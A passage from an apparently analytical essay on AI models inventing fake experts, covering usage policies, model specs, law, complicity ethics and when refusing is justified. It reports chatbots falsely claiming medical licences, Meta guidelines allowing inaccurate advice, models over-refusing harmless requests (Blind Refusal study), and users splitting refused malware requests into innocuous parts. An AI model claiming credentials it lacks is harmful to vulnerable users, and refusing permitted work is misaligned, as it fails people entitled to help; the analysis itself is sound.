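| OpenAI | Not by name | Yes, as deceit or fraud | No |
| Google | Only as help with a deceptive claim | Yes | It may make artistic exceptions |
| Meta (Llama) | Not by name, apart from fake reviews | Yes, as fraud, disinformation or fake engagement | No |
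| SpaceXSI | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes | No |
| ElevenLabs | Its policy covers creation and attempts | Its policy covers use, judged in context | It considers the purpose |

Most of these rules depend on what the user intends to do with the persona, which the company has to infer from a request, an account history or a complaint. If it decides that a user has broken the rules, it can restrict or close the account. OpenAI and ElevenLabs both let users appeal. Anthropic notes that a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

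### Rules for the model

A usage policy sets out what people may do with a model, while a behaviour specification sets out what the model should do, and the two can differ on the same request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains this division and ranks the model's instructions. A few "root" rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, the app developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and context can override them.

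Suppose a user asks for Dr Farncombe's biography and says nothing else. The user's instruction stands unless it conflicts with a higher-level one. The root rules mostly cover serious matters such as catastrophic risks and physical harm, but they also forbid models to break the law. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI separately promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. One biography with no stated purpose does not obviously conflict with any of this, but forty biographies for forty supplement pages probably would if the model knew about the pages.

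OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that care means attending to the people affected. Those people could include customers who never see the conversation.

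Newsroom America describes honesty as being truthful about what the model itself knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could therefore be honest with the supplement seller while writing a biography that will deceive the seller's customers. Any objection to the biography would have to be based on the harm it might do.

The update also adds a subsection on considering context carefully, which covers what the model should infer from earlier conversations and stored memories. A user who spent last week designing supplement labels might then get a different answer from one who had been plotting a novel. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and much the same ranking. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases,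 and a request for a biography with no stated purpose is a hard case.

He also quotes a root-level rule for models that act on a user's behalf. They should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. An agent asked to post Dr Farncombe's testimonial on a live shop "as a test" should therefore consider that real customers may read it.

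Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, relies more on character and less on rules, as Mowshowitz notes. Its honesty standards apply to Claude's sincere assertions, not to performative ones such as a role-play or persuasive essay the user requested. Claude can therefore write as Dr Farncombe without lying, as in Searle's account of fiction, but it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Whether Claude should help the seller then depends on the harm to third parties, as it does for OpenAI's models.

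A company's internal rules for a model can also be looser than its public rules for users. Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document covering the company's own chatbots, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that the document permitted the chatbots to give inaccurate medical advice. PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids* reports that it also let them make things up if they added a disclaimer.

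### Reviews, testimonials and experts

Laws have real penalties, which usage policies lack, but legislators wrote most of the relevant ones without invented experts in mind.

| Law | Applies since | What it targets | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews and testimonials | 21 October 2024 | Fake consumer reviews, fake consumer and celebrity testimonials | $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate |
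| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | 6 April 2025 for its consumer rules | Fake consumer reviews and misleading selling | 10% of worldwide turnover for a large company |
| California's AB 489 | 1 January 2026 | AI that implies it has a health care licence | Depends on existing licensing law, with each use a separate violation |
| New York's law on synthetic performers | 9 June 2026 | Advertisements with undisclosed AI-generated people | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
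| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Undisclosed chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, forbids businesses to write, create or sell a testimonial that misrepresents whether the person giving it exists. The rule covers only testimonials that people would take for the views of a consumer or a celebrity with experience of the product. That definition does not clearly fit Dr Farncombe, because she isn't famous and her biography doesn't mention taking the beetroot herself. The FTC could argue that a doctor who recommends a supplement to her patients has experience of it. The definition would clearly fit her if the seller added "I take it every morning".

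Older rules fill the gap, though with less force. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, anyone an advertisement presents as an expert must have the expertise. Since 2023 the guides have defined an endorser as someone who is *or appears to be* a person, group or institution, so the seller cannot defend itself by saying that Dr Farncombe does not exist. The guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive practices, but are not themselves law. Under that ban, the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender.

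The FTC's rule also bars a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent. This could apply to an American seller that set up a site like Health Insider, the supposed news site in the Kilo investigation. The rule might be harder to apply to the site's doctors than to the site itself.

The FTC has changed its position on whether it can act against a company for making a tool that others can use to deceive. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of supplying the means of deception, because its review generator turned a few words of input into detailed reviews full of claims the user had never made. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from selling such a service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. In December 2025 the commission set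 the order aside, saying that its own complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

As Ferguson argued, a review generator has honest uses, such as helping a satisfied customer who writes badly. But a tool that makes up the details of a customer's experience is much harder to use honestly than one that corrects their spelling. Currently, the FTC is unlikely to act against an American company that offers a general chatbot merely because a user asked the chatbot to create Dr Farncombe.

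In Britain, the 2024 Act bans submitting or commissioning reviews falsely presented as someone's genuine experience. Websites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines without going to court. An endorsement by an invented expert may not count as a consumer review, but the Act also bans misleading customers in ways likely to affect what they buy. A made-up cardiologist on a product page seems a clear example of this.

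The beetroot seller's advertisement would break the law in Britain and the EU even if Dr Farncombe existed. The EU's 2006 regulation on nutrition and health claims, which Britain kept after leaving, bans health claims in food advertising that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation. Supplements count as food. The rule is easier to apply than most in this area, because a regulator would need to prove only that the seller used a doctor's recommendation to promote a health benefit, not that the seller invented the doctor.

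Criminal law is slower but covers more conduct. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or cause a loss. A seller can commit this offence even if no customer is deceived. The Act also makes it an offence to make or supply an "article", including electronic data, knowing that it is designed for fraud, and an invented expert's biography could qualify. This is one of the few laws that punish people for creating an invented expert as well as for using one.

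Consumer law applies less clearly to comments sent to journalists than to product pages. The FTC's definition of a testimonial requires an advertising or promotional message, and someone reading a newspaper article about hot weather doesn't think she is reading a mattress advertisement. A regulator could argue that the quotation was disguised promotion, since the marketing agency sent it to get a link. The regulator would probably have to show that the invented sleep consultant affected what somebody bought, even though the marketing agency wanted a higher search ranking.

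### Laws that require a label

New York requires advertisers to disclose invented people in advertisements but does not ban them. Its law defines a synthetic performer as an AI-generated figure that gives the impression of a human performance but is not recognisable as any real performer. "Dr. Valentine", the avatar in surgical scrubs, closely fits this definition. Whoever makes the advertisement must conspicuously disclose such a performer if they know about it. Audio advertisements are exempt, as are advertisements for films, games and similar works if they use the performer in the same way as the work itself.

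The label required by the New York law need only disclose the synthetic performer, not that the doctor is invented. An advertiser could therefore comply and still deceive people about the credential. That deception would have to be challenged under the general ban on deceptive advertising.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits the duties between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them in their business. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Amendments agreed in May 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until December to add those marks.

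The Act requires businesses that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. It defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles *existing* persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. On a literal reading, Dr Farncombe's portrait may not be a deepfake, because it resembles nobody in particular. A regulator could argue that a video of her in a recognisable hospital resembles an existing place. It would still be odd to require a label for a fake of David Taylor-Robinson but not for an invented paediatrician.

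The law treats fiction more leniently than most usage policies do. When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the maker need only disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in the credits. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An editor who reads an AI-written column by an invented analyst, believes it and prints it would therefore not have to label it.

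### Chatbots that claim a licence

A chatbot that tells a user it is a psychiatrist raises a different problem, because it may be that nobody intended to deceive. On Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, members of the public design characters for others to talk to, and many have made therapists. A creator might describe a character as "a caring psychologist", and the model can then add a doctorate that the creator never mentioned.

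In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and the authorities in every state to investigate both companies for enabling unlicensed practice. The complaint described therapist characters that claimed to be licensed and gave licence numbers. The federation had also made a character on Meta's platform, with instructions that it was not a licensed professional, but when a tester asked, it claimed a licence in North Carolina. The American Psychological Association had already raised similar concerns with the FTC.

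Texas opened an investigation of the same two companies in August 2025. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner in May 2026, alleging that it was practising medicine unlawfully. According to the state, a character called Emilie told an investigator that she was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. The company says that the characters are fictional and that it tells users so in prominent disclaimers.

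The disclaimers are a serious defence under the audience test, because somebody who knows that Emilie is a fictional character is not relying on her licence. But when a user asks Emilie directly whether she is qualified, she says yes, which can weaken the effect of a general notice at the edge of the screen. The people most likely to believe her may be those who most need a real psychiatrist. If they ask because they are unsure whether the notice applies to medical advice, her answer removes a doubt that might have protected them.

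States have begun to write laws that can be enforced without identifying a person who lied. California has long banned people without a licence from using titles and phrases that imply they have one. AB 489 extends those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or in how it works. It also forbids wording that implies the system's advice comes from a licensed human. Licensing boards can enforce the law, so in principle the Medical Board of California can now pursue a software company over the titles its chatbot uses.

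AB 489 applies more clearly to a conversation than to a video. If Dr Farncombe answers patients' questions through an avatar, the seller is clearly offering advice through an AI system and implying that a doctor backs it. But if she appears only in a YouTube video that AI generated last year, the seller can argue that no AI system is advising anyone. California's older laws on professional titles might still apply.

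Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's law, in effect since July 2025, forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Illinois restricts the service as well as the claims made about it, so a company could break the law there even if its chatbot told users it was software.

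These laws impose much the same requirement on companies as the clause in OpenAI's policies against claiming credentials for an AI. Anthropic instead requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI and a qualified person to review any individual medical advice before it reaches the patient. A therapist character that disclosed it was an AI would still violate the second requirement if it gave such advice without review.

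### When lying about credentials is protected speech

American legislatures cannot simply ban false credentials, because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects some lies about oneself. At a meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor, though he had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to lie about having a military decoration.

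In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, but the six justices gave different reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, refused to exclude false statements as a category from First Amendment protection. The Act applied to lies told anywhere, to anyone, for any reason, and he feared that upholding it would let the government list subjects on which lying was a crime. He thought that ridicule had dealt with Alvarez well enough and that a public database of medal holders would expose others. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, would have given false statements of fact less protection, but he also found the Act too broad. He suggested that a narrower law, aimed at lies that cause specific harm, might survive.

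Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argued that such lies have no value in themselves and had seriously harmed the real recipients by devaluing the medal. A doctor might argue much the same about invented cardiologists. Kennedy's remedy, a public database, works less well against fake doctors because medical registers are already public and few customers check them before buying a supplement.

Alvarez had gained nothing tangible from his lie, and Kennedy made clear that the government may still punish false claims made "to effect a fraud or secure moneys or other valuable considerations", such as job offers. Congress followed this distinction in the Stolen Valor Act of 2013, which applies only to people who lie about certain decorations to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

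The decision therefore protects someone who invents a doctorate to impress people at parties, at least from a general law against doing so. Advertising has weaker protection, and under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) misleading commercial speech has none. *Alvarez* is therefore unlikely to stop the FTC from acting against a supplement seller who puts a made-up cardiologist on a product page.

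A YouTube channel like Claire Whitmore's is harder to classify, because its videos can earn advertising money without selling viewers anything. The channel's operators profit from the false credential, which seems to fit Kennedy's exception, but the money comes from advertisers, who may not care whether she is a surgeon. A prosecutor would have a much easier case over her e-book, because viewers paid for it based on her claimed career.

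Political speech gets the most legal protection. The Supreme Court has long defended anonymous pamphlets, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material. An American who invents a professor to praise a candidate, and asks for no money, may be breaking the rules of every company in the table without committing a crime. Manuel Godsin's operators have a weaker First Amendment claim, since foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke it.

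Britain's National Security Act 2023 fits operations like Godsin's better than any consumer rule. Under the Act, interfering in British politics for a foreign power is an offence if the conduct involves a misrepresentation, which can include a false identity. The maximum sentence is 14 years, although someone running a fake academic from Russia is unlikely to go to prison.

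## The argument for refusing and the objections to it

Regulators and prosecutors mostly act after somebody has used an invented expert. A model that refuses to help acts earlier, and usually on much less information. The case for refusing anyway rests on four premises:

1. Somebody who presents an invented expert as real wrongs the people who rely on her.
2. Anyone who knowingly supplies a substantial part of her shares responsibility for that wrong.
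3. A model can often tell that a user means to present her as real.
4. Refusing prevents enough harm to justify its cost to legitimate users.

People can reject one of these claims and accept the rest. Someone might agree that a supplement seller wrongs customers by inventing Dr Farncombe, and that ChatGPT's help contributes to this, but still think refusing is pointless because the seller will write the biography by hand.

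### When the invented expert gives good advice

Suppose the seller pays a pharmacist to check every sentence, and Dr Farncombe only tells people to eat less salt and keep taking their tablets. Customers who follow her advice do as well as if a real cardiologist had given it, so it is hard to identify anyone she has harmed.

But the customers also thought that a cardiologist would be accountable for the advice. If a trial next year shows that one of her tips is dangerous, there is no cardiologist to correct the page, and a customer who writes to her about chest pain will reach the seller instead.

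If the advice is good, the seller also has less excuse for hiding its source. The page could name the pharmacist. A seller who invents a cardiologist instead presumably expects her title, which nobody involved has earned, to persuade people in a way the pharmacist's would not.

The wrong can still be slight. An invented sleep consultant who tells newspaper readers to open a window has deceived them, but few of them would mind much. A model has a much weaker reason to refuse to help with her than with an invented cardiologist.

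### Who shares the blame with the publisher

The seller chooses to publish the biography and takes the customers' money. On one view, this makes the seller alone responsible, just as nobody blames Microsoft when someone types a false CV in Word.

Most accounts of complicity would agree about Word, but not about every chatbot. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal. People who commit the wrong together are more than accomplices, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone who pardons a wrong afterwards may contribute nothing to it, and so not be complicit.

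According to Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Lepora and Goodin hold an accomplice responsible when she acted voluntarily, contributed to the wrong, and believed, or should have believed, that the other person was doing wrong and that her act would help. Microsoft contributes to a false CV written in Word but has no reason to know about it. A signwriter meets every condition by painting "Dr O. Farncombe, Cardiologist" on a brass plate for a man who has just explained that he never went to medical school. A chatbot is closer to the signwriter than to Microsoft if its user has explained the plan.

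It is debatable whether a chatbot can know anything in the sense that blame requires. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses the term "complicit facilitation" for a model's help with an illicit instruction. That definition doesn't mention what the model knows, which makes it useful for counting bad answers but not for assigning blame.

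The company behind the chatbot is a more plausible accomplice. It decides in advance how its model will treat requests, knowing that some will come from fraudsters, although it doesn't read most of them. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) divides responsibility among developers, the institutions that deploy AI and the users who write the prompts, and argues that dividing it doesn't dilute it or make the shares equal. The company can therefore bear some of the blame even if the seller bears most of it.

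In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that an accomplice's blame depends on four things: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible she was for her own act, how much that act contributed to the wrong, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. An AI company shares very little of the seller's purpose, since its usage policy probably forbids the fraud.

Catholic moral theology similarly distinguishes "formal" cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's intention, from "material" cooperation, which means helping without sharing it. Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with Evil* explains that material cooperation is sometimes justified, but needs a better reason the more it contributes to the wrong and the more it encourages others to join in. A company has a good reason to offer the public a chatbot even though some people will misuse it. It is much harder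 to justify finishing Dr Farncombe's biography once the seller has said what it is for.

Companies could also reply that their help makes no difference, because another chatbot would have written the same biography. Katz answers a similar defence from shoppers who buy dresses made by slaves. Suppose ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have killed him. No single thrower made a difference, but it seems wrong to say that none of them helped to cause his death. Katz thinks an act can be a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of events that was enough to bring about the result. If four people vote for a measure that needs three votes, each vote is a cause, because it belongs to a group of three that would have been just enough to pass the measure.

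Dr Farncombe's case is simpler than Chen's. Her customers read the biography that a particular chatbot wrote, and the one a rival chatbot might have written had no effect.

Katz also points out that a very small contribution may be only slightly wrong, and doubts that buying one dress among a million is usually wrong, all things considered. For this reason, the premise covers only people who supply a *substantial* part. A chatbot that writes the whole persona and answers her customers clearly supplies a substantial part. ChatGPT's posts promoting the Burke Institute are a more doubtful case.

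Christopher Kutz's account of joint action, which Katz also discusses, gives less reason to blame the company. Kutz holds people responsible for what a group does if they share the group's goal and act to further it, even if they make no difference to the outcome. His example is the air crews who bombed Dresden. An AI company doesn't share the seller's goal, but neither does a signwriter who only wants his fee, and it would be odd to say he had done nothing wrong.

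The company may be less to blame if the seller lies and says that the biography is for a novel. It has still contributed to the fraud, but it had no good reason to suspect it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, includes a category of contributors who are complicit but not blameworthy, and a company that took reasonable care might belong there. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that at least part of the responsibility shifts to a user who gives false context to get help.

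### Telling a fraud from a novel

Some users make their intentions obvious. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and then messages in the experts' voices. They often pasted in what seemed to be their targets' replies and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation in character. In another case, OpenAI found that a few users described themselves as scam workers, for instance by listing their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

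Most people reveal less than this about their intentions. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the abuse it finds involves "gray zone" requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, which could be innocent or harmful depending on context. Refusals can also push users towards such requests. When ChatGPT refused to write malware for a Russian-speaking developer, the developer asked for harmless-looking components instead. Somebody inventing a cardiologist could also ask for the parts separately.

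In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle requests with unclear intentions. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a malicious and an ambiguous version of the same task. They worded each ambiguous request in five ways and sent all five to 20 models. On average, a model answered safely every time in 53% of the sets and unsafely every time in 21%. In the other 25%, the safety of the answer varied with the wording, even though the meaning was the same. The requests covered fraud and six other kinds of harm but did not specifically address invented experts. Another model graded the answers and was least accurate on the ambiguous requests, so the percentages are approximate.

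Failure to recognise the risk explained only some of the unsafe answers. Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

OpenAI has tried to make its models rely less on guesses about what users intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way of training them to help as much as they can while keeping the answer itself safe. This works well when the danger lies in details that a model can leave out, such as the quantities in a recipe for poison. Dr Farncombe's biography has no such details, and the words that deceive a customer would be harmless in a novel. Vague answers are often unsafe too. Uppaal and colleagues judged 58% of general, high-level answers to the ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 19% of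 answers in which the model did a safer version of the task instead.

A model can often detect a fraud when the user explains it or carries it on over a long conversation, but usually not from a request for a single biography.

### How much AI adds

Refusing might prevent very little, even if a model recognised every fraud, because anyone can invent a cardiologist in ten minutes without AI. The people who invented Raphael Badani did so without a capable language model in 2020, and the Kilo advertisements used stock photographs for some of their doctors.

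If one company refuses a user, that user can also switch to an open-weight model. The user who wanted ChatGPT's help against Sanae Takaichi also had it polish reports on similar operations. According to those reports, the operations had hundreds of staff and already ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

AI companies' investigations also suggest that abusers mostly do what they did before, only faster. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that most of the scammers it caught were adding AI to existing schemes to save effort and reach more people. It also found no evidence that its models had given hackers new abilities.

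However, doing an old thing more cheaply can greatly increase the number of victims. In a 2012 paper, Cormac Herley of Microsoft asked why scammers say they are from Nigeria when everyone has heard of Nigerian scams. His answer was that every reply costs a scammer time, so it pays to open with a story that puts off everyone except the most gullible. A conversation is worth having, on average, if

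s × v > c

where s is the share of conversations that end in a payment, v is the average payment and c is the cost of a conversation. If victims pay $1,000 and a conversation costs $10 in wages, one target in a hundred has to pay. If a chatbot cuts the cost to ten cents, one in ten thousand is enough. Scammers can then profitably pursue many people who would once have been too sceptical to bother with.

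These figures are only illustrative, but scammers do use AI in this way. One operation's advertisements led Indonesian men to a dating service's AI "receptionist", which flirted with them before passing them to staff who used ChatGPT. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once, though OpenAI could not verify this. The operation did not involve an invented expert, but the same arrangement would suit an invented financial adviser.

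Another scam operation invited people into WhatsApp groups where an "investment expert" chatted with several investors of varying experience. The scammers had created every part of the conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. A visitor would have seen a respected expert with satisfied followers, a scene that would have taken a lot of work to fake by hand in fluent English.

Quick replies and a consistent biography also remove some of the signs that helped to expose personas like Oliver Taylor and Amani Shahan. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about a group that sent deceptive emails to think tanks and chip companies, finding that AI helped it make fewer language mistakes, add better local detail and change its approach faster when something failed.

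A refusal matters most when the model would have supplied something the user could not easily get elsewhere. A fraudster can easily invent a name without the model's help, but might struggle to answer a thousand customers as Dr Farncombe, at least until they set up another model. No refusal affects an invented expert's access to a large audience, which is the most valuable thing such an expert can have.

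There is hardly any direct evidence of how much harm refusals prevent. OpenAI learned that its refusal had not stopped the campaign against Takaichi when the user came back with a progress report. A user who gave up after a refusal would have no progress to report, so takedown reports are likely to omit the refusals that worked.

### The case for permissive tools

The people who lose most from refusals include some, such as novelists, whom free societies particularly want to protect. Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* opens with a comic foreword by John Ray, Jr., Ph.D., a prize-winning scholar whom Nabokov made up to introduce the narrator's manuscript. Anyone asking a chatbot for such a foreword would be asking it to invent an academic, give him a fake doctorate and have him vouch for a fictional document.

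Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept that restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promises users freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping safeguards against real harm. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It also warns that some people use creative writing as a shield, but presents this as a concern to weigh against the value of the work, not as a reason to refuse.

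OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues more broadly that if OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everybody. This is a good reason not to refuse people whose projects are merely controversial, such as someone planning a hoax like Alan Sokal's, but a poor reason to help with fraud, which hardly anyone defends and OpenAI's usage policies forbid.

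Pseudonymous speech under repression is the hardest case for anyone who favours refusing. A doctor in a dictatorship might want to tell foreign readers how many patients are dying in her hospital. She might ask a model for a false name, city and speciality, and for English with no trace of her first language. Her readers rely on her being a doctor who has seen these deaths, which is true, and most of the false details protect her without misleading them about anything important. But the Burke Institute's operators also asked ChatGPT to hide signs of where they came from, so a model would have trouble distinguishing her from them.

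She might well be refused. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models from seven families declined 75% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The requests were invented for the study and were not about personas, so the figure is only a rough guide. But the models often refused even when the request involved nothing dangerous and they had discussed what was wrong with the rule.

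However, protecting a real witness is different from making one up. In 2011, journalists around the world followed a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, supposedly by a young woman named Amina Arraf. When the blog announced that armed men had seized her, people tried to find her. The author was Tom MacMaster, an American studying in Edinburgh, who said he had wanted to draw attention to real events in Syria. Gay activists in Syria complained that he had put them in danger. The hoax also gave the Syrian government an excuse to dismiss real bloggers as inventions, so pseudonymous writers also have reason to object to invented ones.

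Some people argue for permissive tools because investigators can learn more by serving suspicious users than by turning them away. The user who had ChatGPT polish reports let OpenAI learn about the inner workings of a Chinese operation that claimed to have used more than 100 tactics against critics. OpenAI matched one report to a fake obituary posted online for a living dissident. OpenAI also notes that the Burke Institute's minor use of ChatGPT led to the exposure of the whole operation.

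But while the company watches, the fraud's targets can still lose money or stop taking their tablets. Watching also makes the company more responsible, because once its investigators understand the fraud, any further help is given knowingly. The investigators might justify this for a few days to identify the other accounts, as police sometimes let a drug shipment continue to its buyers, but they could hardly justify it for months.

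Monitoring users closely also conflicts with protecting pseudonymous speech. The dissident doctor needs a chatbot that will help her hide and a company that won't read her drafts and wonder who she is. Supporters of permissive tools can't easily promise both privacy for her and surveillance of the Burke Institute, because the company has to look at users' accounts to tell the two apart.

Refusing a request does not necessarily stop a company from monitoring the user, since the user whose request about Takaichi ChatGPT refused came back. One careless user's return does not prove that others would return, but a company can refuse the worst requests and still investigate the account.

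### Clear requests and ambiguous ones

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending it the same message, because its answer works more like a policy than a single choice. This gives a way to compare what refusing prevents with what it costs. Refusing is worthwhile if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the share of senders who mean to deceive people, q is the chance that a refusal stops one of them, H is the average harm that stopping one prevents, and C is the average harm that a refusal does to a legitimate user.

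Nobody has measured these quantities for invented experts, so the figures below are guesses. In the first column, each user asks for a cardiologist's biography and says it should convince customers she is real. In the second, each user asks for the same biography without giving a reason. The figures are based on the assumption that one refusal in a hundred stops a deceiver.

| Out of 1,000 requests | User states the plan | User gives no reason |
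|---|---|---|
| Senders who mean to deceive | 950 | 20 |
| Deceivers whom refusing stops | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| Legitimate users turned away | 50 | 980 |
| Legitimate users turned away for each deceiver stopped | About 5 | 4,900 |

Refusing the stated plan is easy to justify, even if refusals rarely work. The few legitimate users, such as researchers testing the chatbot, lose little and can usually explain why they are asking.

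Turning away 4,900 people to stop one fake cardiologist is harder to justify, but not absurd. A single invented doctor who persuades patients to stop taking their statins could do more harm than thousands of brief annoyances. But most invented doctors probably never find an audience, and a biography is among the easiest parts of the deception to write without AI, so even an estimate of one in a hundred may be too high.

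A policy of refusing every request for an invented expert would probably deter more legitimate users than fraudsters. Both can write the biography themselves or try another chatbot, but someone who expects to make money from an invented doctor has more reason to persist than a nurse preparing a training exercise.

All four premises therefore hold well enough when a user states a deceptive plan. The seller wrongs the customers, the company would be helping knowingly, the model can identify the request as deceptive, and refusing inconveniences legitimate users so little that it is justified even if it prevents little harm. When a user gives no reason, presenting the doctor as real would still be wrong, but the company has no particular reason to think that this user will do it. The model can't distinguish deceptive users from legitimate ones, and most of the people it refused would have done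 nothing wrong.

Many requests fall between these two. A medical licence with a registration number, for example, has fewer innocent uses than a paragraph about a cardiologist's career. Higher stakes can also justify refusing on weaker evidence, so a model should refuse more readily to invent a doctor who will advise on chest pain than a consultant who will advise on pillows.

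## How a model and its provider should respond

A model that cannot tell whether a cardiologist's biography is for a novel or a product page can write it or refuse, but it can also ask the user, write something that is hard to misuse by accident, or supply only the parts that are true. The provider can also look for patterns that appear only across many conversations.

### Five possible answers

A model should help fully with most requests for invented experts. A novelist can get a biography of a fictional cardiologist without explaining why she wants it. A supplement seller who gives no reason would get the same biography, but he could have written a paragraph like that himself.

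A model can apply the audience test by asking where the text will appear. The question works best with honest people who haven't thought about the problem, such as a clinic owner who replies "on our website" and then realizes that patients will believe the text. A dishonest seller can get around it by claiming to be writing a novel. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, models should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives.

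A model that asks a clarifying question also has to use the answer sensibly. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) measured what models did after users clarified their intentions. Qwen3-Next-80B became the most useful, but its harmfulness also rose the most, by 2.4 compared with 0.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which recovered less of its usefulness. Sometimes nobody is there to answer, as when a script requests forty biographies overnight. According to the 2025 Model Spec, a model used through OpenAI's API can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

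A model can instead write the biography and clearly label it as fiction, for example by putting "fictional cardiologist" in the same sentence as her qualifications. A web designer who wants filler text loses nothing. The label would irritate a novelist, and a dishonest seller could delete it in seconds, so labels mainly prevent accidental deception.

The model could also help with the honest part of what the user wants. Someone who asks for an invented expert often wants customers to trust a shop. The model could describe a qualification that someone at the shop really has, write under a pen name that the page discloses as one, or draft a sample testimonial marked for replacement with a customer's own words. The true version is usually less impressive, and a shop with no expert may have little to describe.

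The best evidence for these middle options comes from Uppaal and colleagues, although they did not test personas. They found that answers were much safer when models did a safer version of an ambiguous task. Direct answers were unsafe 52% of the time, almost as often as vague ones.

If the model changes the task, it should tell the user. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate a chatbot's replies. Among the ways of withholding help, participants disliked "partial compliance" least, and it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the study defines partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative while being deliberately vague, and that never mentions anything is missing. It would be odd to mislead the user in order to prevent deception. Openly declining and offering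 something related scored worse than partial compliance but better than a flat refusal. It still seems the better choice, because a shop owner who doesn't know why the credential is missing may add one.

Declining and saying why keeps the provider from knowingly helping with a fraud and lets a user the model has misunderstood explain. It also shows a fraudster what to leave out next time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Most of the models justified their refusals mainly by what was wrong with the request rather than by their own rules or limits, which puts the blame on the user. That is fair to someone who has announced a fraud, but it would insult a clinic manager whose nutritionist exists. A better refusal explains the problem with the text, which is that customers would rely on a qualification nobody holds, and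 offers to write about a real person.

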